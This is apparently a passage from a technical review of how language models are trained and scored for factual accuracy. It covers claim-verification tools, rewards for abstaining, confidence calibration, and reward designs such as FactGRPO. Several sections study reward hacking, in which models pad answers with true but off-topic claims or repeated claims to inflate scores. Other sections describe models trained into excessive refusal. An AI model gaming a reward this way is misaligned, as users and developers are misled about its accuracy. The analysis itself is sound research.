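| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Yes | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 | No, it was 1911 | Unsupported |
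| Marie and Pierre Curie spent their honeymoon cycling | Yes | Unsupported |
| Marie Curie's life is a lighthouse for young scientists | Not checkable | Left out |

Four of six claims count as supported, so the precision is 0.67. For the same text, a program that kept the lighthouse claim and found no evidence for it would report 4/7, or 0.57, and one that dropped both the lighthouse and Warsaw claims would report 3/5, or 0.60. Five of the six checkable claims are true, a share of 0.83.

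### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach for biographies. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against English Wikipedia. They chose biographies because these contain specific, objective statements and because Wikipedia covers people well. They defined the score by what Wikipedia supports, not by what is true in general.

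Human annotators first scored three commercial systems. InstructGPT reached 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. The annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, and the published scores match a calculation that counts these facts in the total but gives them no credit. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so excluding irrelevant facts would raise its score to about 85%.

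An automatic version retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether each fact is true or false. Its best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but verdicts on single facts were much less accurate. For ChatGPT's biographies, one variant's overall score differed from the human score by only 0.4 points, while another's differed by 6.8 points. The second was better at spotting individual unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80 against 71. (F1 combines the share of flagged facts that were unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that were flagged, and 100 is perfect.) The first variant's errors went in both directions and cancelled out in the average. A training reward scores one answer at a time, with perhaps 30 claims, so errors cancel out far less.

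SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) appeared in 2024 and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could cover 38 topics. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), the program rewrites each fact to stand alone, drops those that a language model judges irrelevant to the question, and runs up to five rounds of searches on each of the rest.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found this relevance check unreliable. On five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For example, when a question asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside, the check discarded the construction date of a castle mentioned as an example in the answer. They also objected that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and figures of speech. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE produced four overlapping claims,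 starting with "Longwood House is a place".

VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning events or states that an outside source could confirm, and it uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns. Three annotators preferred SAFE's claim lists to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements. SAFE also checks whether each claim is relevant, to catch cases such as a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and adds that the Nile is in Egypt. VeriScore has no such check; Song and colleagues had not seen models do this.

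| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Biographies | Fact-seeking questions on 38 topics | Long answers of many kinds |
| Claims extracted | Everything | Everything, rewritten to stand alone | Verifiable claims only |
| Evidence | The person's Wikipedia page | Google Search, up to five rounds | Google Search, one query, up to ten results |
| Off-topic claims | No credit from human annotators | A language model drops them | They count like any other claim |

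An "unsupported" verdict from VeriScore seldom means that the evidence contradicts the claim. When annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 2.8% contradicted, and VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported". Song and colleagues then examined 15 of the inconclusive claims more closely. The full web page behind a search snippet confirmed one, two were too vague to check, and more searching found weak evidence against one of the remaining twelve. Many of these claims linked several things. One was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers.

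All three programs judge each claim alone, so they miss errors in how claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines an American football figure named Dick Hanley with a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports each sentence for one of the two, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, although the person it describes never existed.

### What newer verifiers change

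*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the reading model. Most newer programs try to cut the number of searches and model calls. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to extract and judge all the claims in an answer together. A design in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* accepts a model's own verdict without a search if the model's confidence is above 0.995, and reads whole web pages for the other claims.

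Wang, Du and colleagues (*ElementCheck*, 2026) question splitting sentences into claims, because a split can change a sentence's meaning or remove context that the judge needs. Their program maps which people, places and things a sentence connects. If the connections are short and coherent, it judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each connection, and writes new, smaller claims only for those it cannot decide.

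*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to run the whole check. The model groups claims about the same subject, searches only when it is unsure about a group, and keeps a short note of the evidence for related claims to share. The paper compared the model with older programs on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labeled claims, and counted how many unsupported claims each program accepted.

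| Verifier | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 90% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42% | 72 |
| SAFE | 66% | 62 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 61 |
| FActScore | 47% | 65 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 65 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 36% | 74 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a program cannot do well by accepting everything. A small model without search accepted nearly every claim. A strong model without search had a higher macro-F1 than any of the older programs here, so the language model inside a verifier may matter as much as the design around it. Even the best programs accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The team that built EAVer ran this comparison and scored only claims that resembled one on the human list. FActScore's claims often did not, so its score covers a smaller part of the data.

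### Two people check VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues independently tested VeriScore on 300 claims, 50 from each of six models: Llama 3.1 8B and five versions they had trained with published factuality methods. Two of the researchers separately labelled every claim as "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not really claims.

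The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both had labelled. On those where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but on only 65% of those it rejected. The published rates imply roughly these counts for the 203 claims involved:

| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepted | 118 | 4 |
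| VeriScore rejected | 28 | 53 |

VeriScore thus rejected about 19% of the claims that both people found supported and accepted about 7% of those they found unsupported. Amatya and colleagues conclude that its precision scores are, if anything, too low. How much too low depends on the mix of claims. About half the sampled claims were ones VeriScore had accepted, but it accepts only about 43% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If 97% of its acceptances and 65% of its rejections were right there, as in the sample, the search results would support about 62% of the claims in the biographies.

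VeriScore's 84% agreement with the annotators is higher than their agreement with each other, but it covers only claims on which the two annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. In a fairer comparison with each annotator separately, VeriScore matched one on 80% of claims and the other on 75%. So on this sample it read search results about as reliably as a second person would. The 65% figure is based on about 80 rejected claims, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

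The audit does not measure how often VeriScore's verdicts are true, because the annotators could use only the evidence in front of them and the comparison counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. If no search result mentioned the Curies' honeymoon, the annotators and VeriScore would all reject a true claim about it, and the audit would count that as a success. In the 35% of wrong rejections, the evidence was there and VeriScore misread it, so missing evidence causes further errors. Min and colleagues measured errors from missing evidence for Wikipedia. They found that 3 of 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support were confirmed elsewhere on the web.

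The 7% is also hard to reconcile with the 50% that Zheng and colleagues report for VeriScore. The two studies used different claims, and Amatya and colleagues judged support from search results alone. If a misleading search result supports a false claim, they would count VeriScore's acceptance as correct, whereas comparison with an independent label would show an error. This may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that VeriScore's false acceptance rate remains uncertain.

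### How much the settings move the score

Claim extraction varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. They also scored one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, and the two scores differed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The evidence source matters far more. When the same verifier checked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for models that wrote at length, and the untrained model's precision fell from 0.35 to 0.14. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two models that had scored below the untrained model now scored above it. Some of the claims that lost support were presumably true but missing from the article, since the web covers much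 more than Wikipedia. Others may have been false but supported in the web search by an inaccurate page or a misread snippet.

Short answers need a judge even though they have no claim list. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Amatya and colleagues graded the answers first with GPT-4o and then with the open model gpt-oss-120b, and up to a third of the labels changed. The switch raised the untrained model's measured accuracy from 42% to 47%. Large differences between models remained, but a gain of a few points could come from the judge alone.

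Another setting concerns length. SAFE and VeriScore combine precision P with an estimate of recall, the share of the facts a full answer should contain:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × recall / (P + recall)

In F1@K, K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. The Curie biography has a precision of 0.67 and four supported claims. Its F1@K is 0.73 with K = 5 and 0.31 with K = 20.

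No outside standard determines what K should be. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models made, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. An answer's score therefore depends on which other models were in the test. Amatya and colleagues computed K for five different pools of models and got values from 5 to 29 for biographies. The untrained model's score on the same responses ranged from 0.44 down to 0.33. The group found only one gain that did not come from one-word answers, and it lost statistical significance when K went from 20 to 23. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the number of supported claims directly.

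Measuring precision requires a rule for responses that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave such responses a precision of 0. One of their models answered nearly everything in about a word, and its precision on general instructions was 0.10, or 0.78 excluding responses without claims.

### What each error does inside a reward

A tester can live with a verifier that is wrong in a steady way, because the comparison between two models may still hold. Training puts more weight on the errors, since the model moves toward whatever earns credit. Let d again be the share of true claims that the verifier rejects, and e the share of false ones that it accepts. A claim with probability p of being true then earns credit with probability

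p(1 − d) + (1 − p)e

The gap between a surely true and a surely false claim is 1 − d − e. It is 0.74 with the audit's rates of d = 0.19 and e = 0.07, and 0.31 with the same d and the 50% false acceptance that Zheng and colleagues report. If the rates were the same for every claim, training would still push in the right direction, only more weakly, but d and e differ from one kind of claim to another.

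True claims that a search cannot find have a high d. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a little-known subject does not by itself put a model at a disadvantage, because it lowers the reward of every answer. But within the group, an answer with well-documented facts scores higher than one with obscure facts. Under FactGRPO's S/(T + 1), the Curie biography gets 4/7, or 0.57. Deleting the true sentence about the honeymoon raises the reward to 0.67. Replacing it with "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" raises the reward to 0.71, the same as correcting the date of the Nobel Prize would. A model trained this way should drift toward encyclopedia facts and away from complex statements, which snippets rarely confirm in full.

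True but irrelevant claims are easy to find, so a model can earn a high reward by making them, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. In the FactGRPO run by Amatya and colleagues, a similar answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez, which mostly explained what garden designers do, earned 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. Song and colleagues had not seen this behaviour in 2024, but by the time of this run it was common, and supported but irrelevant claims appeared in about two fifths of the long responses from every model that wrote at length. The untrained model produced them too, so a reward without a relevance check rewards something the model already does.

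Repetition can also inflate a score. VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims about the same woman. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could reach perfect precision by repeating ten times that he is a human. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

False claims that sound typical have a high e. Several of the checkers that Min and colleagues tested accepted the false statement that the Canadian architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. A model that guesses nationalities from names would be rewarded for this error, and the language-model habits behind the guess would also help it pass the check.

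A relevance filter would remove the reward for padding, but it also makes mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or not, and filtering by these labels lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. Among claims on which the two annotators agreed, 99% of those the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. As part of a reward, the filter would withhold credit from many relevant facts, much as SAFE's check did with the castle.

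## Experiments with short answers: how to score "I don't know"

With short answers, the scoring program only compares one answer with one reference, so it avoids most of the errors that claim-checkers make. This makes it easier to attribute a difference between two trained models to their rewards.

### Two rewards on the same questions

For TruthRL, Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on factual questions from the CRAG dataset. They compared a two-valued reward, which scores an abstention like a wrong answer, with a three-valued reward, which scores it 0. They tested the models on new CRAG questions and on three datasets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, which asks for single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require linking several facts. They ran every comparison with and without retrieved documents in the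 prompt, and the prompt always offered "I don't know" as an option.

The table gives percentages averaged over the four sets. The abstention column is what remains after correct and wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | Untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Two-valued | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Three-valued | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
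| Qwen, no documents | Untrained | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Two-valued | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Three-valued | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama, with documents | Untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Two-valued | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Three-valued | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | Untrained | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | Two-valued | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | Three-valued | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

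Without documents, the two-valued reward turned Llama's abstentions into guesses. Abstentions fell by 14.8 points, while correct answers rose by 4.6 and wrong ones by 10.2. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 32.6 points, replacing almost all of them with abstentions, while correct answers fell by 1.1 points. Llama's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 38% to 60%. It learned few new facts, if any, but it got better at choosing which questions to answer.

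The model trained on the three-valued reward also answered fewer questions correctly than the model trained on the two-valued reward, by 5.7 to 10.3 points across the four settings. Someone who can easily check answers and wants the best guess every time would be better off with the two-valued model.

Training also did not produce the best possible behaviour. On MuSiQue without documents, Llama with the three-valued reward got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. MuSiQue was the hardest of the four sets, and the caution learned on CRAG may not have fully transferred to it.

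Supervised training on "I don't know" labels worked less well than training with the three-valued reward. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was correct, and trained the model to copy the labels. Without documents, Llama then answered 19.9% of questions correctly and 33.5% incorrectly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this model abstained on 91% of the questions. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the untrained model.

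### Abstention during training

Under the two-valued reward, abstentions soon almost disappeared, as the arithmetic of GRPO predicts. For the three-valued reward, Wei and colleagues sorted the groups of rollouts into two types. The share of abstentions rose throughout training in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, but fell in groups with an abstention and at least one correct answer. GRPO compares rollouts within each group, which explains both trends.

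The final behaviour fits this account. On the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-valued model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the two-valued model was wrong nearly every time. On questions that invite guessing, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the drop came from more correct answers.

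Wei and colleagues also listed questions the model could not answer and tried giving 1 point for abstaining on them. This reduced Llama's errors under the two-valued reward from 47.7% to 38.3%, but made almost no difference under the three-valued one (18.8% against 18.9%). They suspect that the list, which they made once before training, went out of date as the model changed.

The same problem may explain their results with offline training. Llama answered 51.1% of questions with documents wrongly after DPO on fixed pairs, compared with 18.8% after online GRPO. Making new pairs after each round reduced the DPO error rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. This experiment favours online training for short answers, whereas the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues found little difference between online and offline training.

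### Training on mathematics also removes refusals

A correct-or-nothing reward can make a model abstain less often even when none of the training questions are about general knowledge. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They then asked the models questions that have no answer, telling them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. Refusals fell for every model on all three test sets. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

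One test set, SelfAware, contains factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?". After ordinary training, the four models refused to answer between 1% and 16% of these.

To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues had a language model make mathematics problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these versions and gave 1 point for refusing to answer them. On SelfAware, refusals rose from 1% to 94% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 9% to 99% for its Instruct version and from 1% to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model improved much less and needed 30% unsolvable problems to learn to refuse.

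Accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell by 0 to 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 10 points on a harder competition set of 40 problems. When half of the training problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. Some of the drop may come from faulty data, since a manual check found that about 13% of the sampled rewritten problems did not meet the standard for an unanswerable question.

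The transfer from mathematics to questions about aliens is striking, but a question nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are, differs from one whose answer the model may not know, such as a stranger's birthday. Whether a model should attempt the birthday question depends on what it learned in pretraining. Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics and physics problems, so a model that refuses 99% of SelfAware questions might also refuse many factual questions it could have answered.

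### Choosing what an abstention is worth

The designer of a three-valued reward has to choose the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values for it and tested the results on CRAG with documents. The table also gives the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, calculated from the threshold formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
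|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value because it gives the highest score for correct minus wrong answers. But that score also gives an abstention 0 points, so it favours a model trained with the same rule. If the test gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained at 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained at 0 would score 49.2.

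The case against a negative reward for abstaining is stronger. Even on a test that subtracts half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0 scores 25.2, while the model trained with −0.5 scores 23.1. Penalising abstention in training produced about one more correct answer per hundred questions, but also more than seven more errors.

Whether "I don't know" should score 0 or 0.5 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, so no experiment can settle it. Raising the score from 0 to 0.5 led to 3.6 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 6.1 fewer correct ones. That is perhaps a good trade for questions about drug doses, but not for trivia.

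### The grader and the size of the model

In another run, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the training answers with a simple rule-based program. The trained model then abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right, probably because the program rejected too many correct answers. If a grader rejects more than half of the correct answers, an attempt earns less on average than an abstention under the 1/0/−1 reward, even when the model is certain.

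One of their examples shows how this can happen. One question in CRAG is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy Award for Album of the Year, and the reference answer is a full sentence saying that she has never won it but has been nominated twice. The model answered 0. A language model accepted this answer, but a program that compares the text of the two answers would reject it.

The choice of judge mattered much less in testing. The trained Llama's error rate on CRAG ranged from 18.2% to 20.2% across three judge models. But all three had a reference answer, and questions from the public rarely come with one. The reward can therefore only train a model on questions with known answers, and users depend on the model's caution carrying over to other questions.

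The gains were smaller for larger models. On CRAG with documents, training cut the error rate from 45.1% to 21.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 27.1% to 18.2% for a Qwen model with 32 billion. For the largest model that Wei and colleagues trained, with 70 billion parameters, the error rate over the four question sets fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while correct answers stayed at about 51%. OpenAI's GPT-5, since succeeded by newer models, was wrong more often on the same questions (28.3%) but right more often (65.1%). It is uncertain how much this training would help a current frontier model.

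### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Models that reason at length before answering can reach a correct answer through false statements, and rewarding only the final answer reinforces those statements. Wei and colleagues had a language model judge whether each piece of reasoning was useful. Before training, the judge rated as useful 92% of the reasoning behind correct answers and 12% of the reasoning behind wrong ones. Rewarding only the final answer raised the overall share rated useful from 50.2% to 56.6%. Adding a separate bonus for good reasoning raised it to 59.1%, but the score for correct minus wrong answers fell from 37.2 to 36.1. Two other ways of combining the rewards did worse on both measures than rewarding the answer alone.

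In KnowRL, Ren and colleagues rewarded the format, the final answer, and supported facts in the reasoning. They trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, with GPT-4o-mini as the fact-checker. They tested them on samples of 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and from a Chinese counterpart.

For the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the error rate on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the number of correct answers stayed at 5 out of 300. The other model, Skywork-OR1, went from 7 correct answers to 6. Ren and colleagues present the result as a model learning the limits of its knowledge. But both models answered almost no SimpleQA questions correctly at the start, so even indiscriminate refusal would have reduced the error rate with hardly any loss of correct answers.

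Ren and colleagues also trained the distilled model with parts of the reward removed, which shows where the refusals came from. The figures are percentages.

| Reward | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: refused | Chinese set: wrong | Chinese set: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0 | 24.0 | 74.3 | 20.0 |
| Format and supported reasoning | 80.7 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 17.3 |
| Format and final answer | 60.7 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 55.0 |
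| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7 | 40.7 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| All three, but refusing scores −1 | 78.7 | 20.3 | 84.3 | 8.7 |

Most of the drop in errors came from the reward for the final answer, which includes 1 point for refusing. Rewarding supported reasoning without this final-answer reward raised the error rate. Adding the reward for supported reasoning to the other two reward terms lowered the error rate on SimpleQA by 3 percentage points, or nine questions, but raised it on the Chinese set by 17 percentage points. One possible reason is that this term favors answering over refusing when refusals come with reasoning that makes no factual claims.

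The last row shows TruthRL's finding in another setting. When a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer, refusals rose at first and then fell sharply as the model went back to guessing. The opposite failure occurred when Amatya and colleagues reran KnowRL and their model collapsed into refusals.

Checking the reasoning did improve scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With only the format and supported-reasoning terms, the distilled model scored 47.5%, compared with 40.9% before training. With the full KnowRL reward, it scored 36.9%. The gain in reasoning and the drop in errors came from different rewards, so combining them did not preserve both.

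*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) scored the reasoning sentence by sentence and changed how the score is used in the update. A small verifier compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. It gives 1 if the passages support the sentence, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check." The reward for a rollout is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

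GRPO then computes one advantage for the whole rollout, and the method reverses its sign for some sentences. Suppose a rollout on the Curie question ends with the wrong answer "1903" and gets an advantage of −1.41. A supported sentence in its reasoning, such as "Curie was born in Warsaw", gets +1.41, so training makes it more likely. A neutral or contradicted sentence keeps −1.41. In a rollout with a positive advantage, a contradicted sentence gets a negative advantage. The sentence scores also give a training signal when every final answer in a group is wrong and a correct-or-nothing reward would give none.

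Li and Ng trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4% for the Qwen base model and from 26.4% to 41.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Ordinary training on the mathematics problems would account for some of that gain, so Li and Ng also compared their method with plain GRPO on the same data. They report that their method did better throughout training on both a mathematics test and a hallucination test, with answers of similar length.

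Their largest gain, from 48% to 83% for the Qwen base model, needs more caution. It was on HaluEval-QA, which asks a model to pick the correct one of two answers. Guessing would score about 50%, yet one of the reasoning models in their comparison scored only 11.6%. A score that far below chance suggests that the test partly measures something other than knowledge, such as whether the model replies in the expected form.

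Li and Ng's method targets false steps in the reasoning. It gives no credit for abstaining, so the reward for the final answer still favours a guess. A reward for abstaining is meant to discourage answers the model should not give.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, gives a correct answer 1 − (1 − q)² points and a wrong one −q². This is 1 point for a correct answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score.

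Apart from scale and a constant, this reward is the same as the one from grading with a random confidence target, so it encourages both good answers and honest confidence.

Damani and colleagues show that some proper scoring rules fail here. The logarithmic score, which adds log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, has no lower limit. With 1 point added for correctness, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The model therefore scores higher with the absurd answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness shrinks this range but never removes it. Damani and colleagues warn of the same problem in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration, the match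 between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs. One or both of the essential paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. To measure calibration, answers were sorted into ten bins by stated confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was averaged across the bins, with 0 being perfect.

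| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: gap | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct-or-nothing reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the confidence term reduced the calibration gap from 37 points to 3 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the six datasets the model had not trained on, the correct-or-nothing reward made calibration worse than in the untrained model, while RLCR halved the gap. When the model was trained on mathematics, accuracy was again almost the same under the two rewards, and the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

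RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks for an analysis of uncertainty, so Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had a gap of only 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A second model, trained only to predict whether the first was right, came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with a gap of 0.07, but this approach requires running two large models.

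As Wei and colleagues point out, a perfectly calibrated model that always answers still gives wrong answers. The RLCR model was wrong on 38% of HotpotQA questions. But a developer could show only the answers with confidence above a cutoff, and change that cutoff later without retraining. With TruthRL, changing the cutoff requires retraining the model with a different reward for abstaining.

How well a cutoff works depends on whether the model gives higher confidence to its correct answers. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the RLCR model rated the correct one higher 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other sets (chance is 50%). A cutoff would therefore still let through many errors and hide many correct answers. The stated confidences are also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. They differ from actual accuracy by 21 points on average, so answers labelled 75%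 could easily be right only about half the time. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and found that, on unfamiliar sets, the confidences of mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

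## Experiments with long answers: combined scores against pass-or-fail scores

A long answer can be accurate in some places and wrong, vague or off the subject in others, and a reward has to combine all of that into one number. The first rewards that developers used on chatbots did not measure accuracy. In 2024 Lin, Gao and colleagues reported in *FLAME* that ordinary alignment, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often makes a model state more falsehoods. They attributed this to both stages of alignment. In the supervised stage, the model copies human-written answers containing facts it never learned in pretraining, which trains it to state things it has not learned. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward favours long, detailed answers, which contain more errors.

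Their remedy used offline training. For factual prompts, the model first learned from its own answers, then trained with DPO on pairs in which one answer was more factual than the other. Tian and colleagues had applied DPO to factual accuracy in 2023, within single subject areas. Two later teams moved to online training and reached opposite conclusions about reward design. Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta added terms to the reward in FactGRPO, while Tong Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI reduced it to pass or fail in Binary RAR.

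### FactGRPO's three terms

For an answer with S supported claims out of T, FactGRPO's full reward is

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first term is factual precision and the second rewards detail. The third represents relevance, where W is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the detail and relevance terms count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 whatever it contains.

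An answer on the wrong subject can still score well on both precision and detail, like the one about Leon Wildes that consisted mostly of immigration law. Such an answer gets no relevance bonus if the judge detects the problem. The judge is the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes its own answer to the prompt and then picks the better of the two. Xilun Chen and colleagues did not try a stronger judge.

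With μ = 0.1, as in the experiments, winning this comparison adds as much to the score as 0.1 of precision, so a precision gap larger than that outweighs it. If an answer about immigration law scored 0.95 for precision and an honest answer about Wildes scored 0.80, the bonus would raise the honest answer only to 0.90.

The starting model does not reason before it answers, so it first went through supervised training. Llama 4, a larger Meta model, wrote 7,000 prompts modelled on real chats and fact-seeking questions. For each of 3,000 prompts, the starting model wrote ten answers with reasoning and was then trained to copy the one with the highest precision. One experiment used the other 4,000 prompts for DPO, and the remaining experiments used them for GRPO with four rollouts per prompt. The table gives averages over six sets of long-form questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons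 in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO, pairs sorted by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO: precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
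| GRPO: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO: all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO: all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised factual precision by 24.7 points and increased the number of true claims in the answers, but GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers more than half the time. Adding the detail term produced the best scores on both factual measures but the lowest win rate, 36.9%. Xilun Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that true but irrelevant general statements had inflated both measures.

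Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, but precision was 1.6 points lower than with training on precision alone. Xilun Chen and colleagues report this version as their main model.

Once the reward includes relevance, the detail term can be used to adjust how many claims answers make. At λ = 0.1, answers had about 15 more supported claims than the main model's and about 6 more unsupported ones. This is consistent with the reward formula. For an answer with 29 of 40 claims supported, an extra claim raises the reward if its probability of being supported is above 0.62, compared with 0.71 without the detail term, and about 71% of the extra claims were supported. The win rate fell back below 50%.

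The effect of the smaller weight is harder to explain. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward, roughly the same as a quarter-point gain in precision. That seems too little to move precision by 4.8 points and the win rate by 6.6. The precision term already rewards padding answers with safe, true claims, so the run with the detail term may have gone further in that direction partly by chance. The paper gives one result per setting, so the size of such chance differences is unknown.

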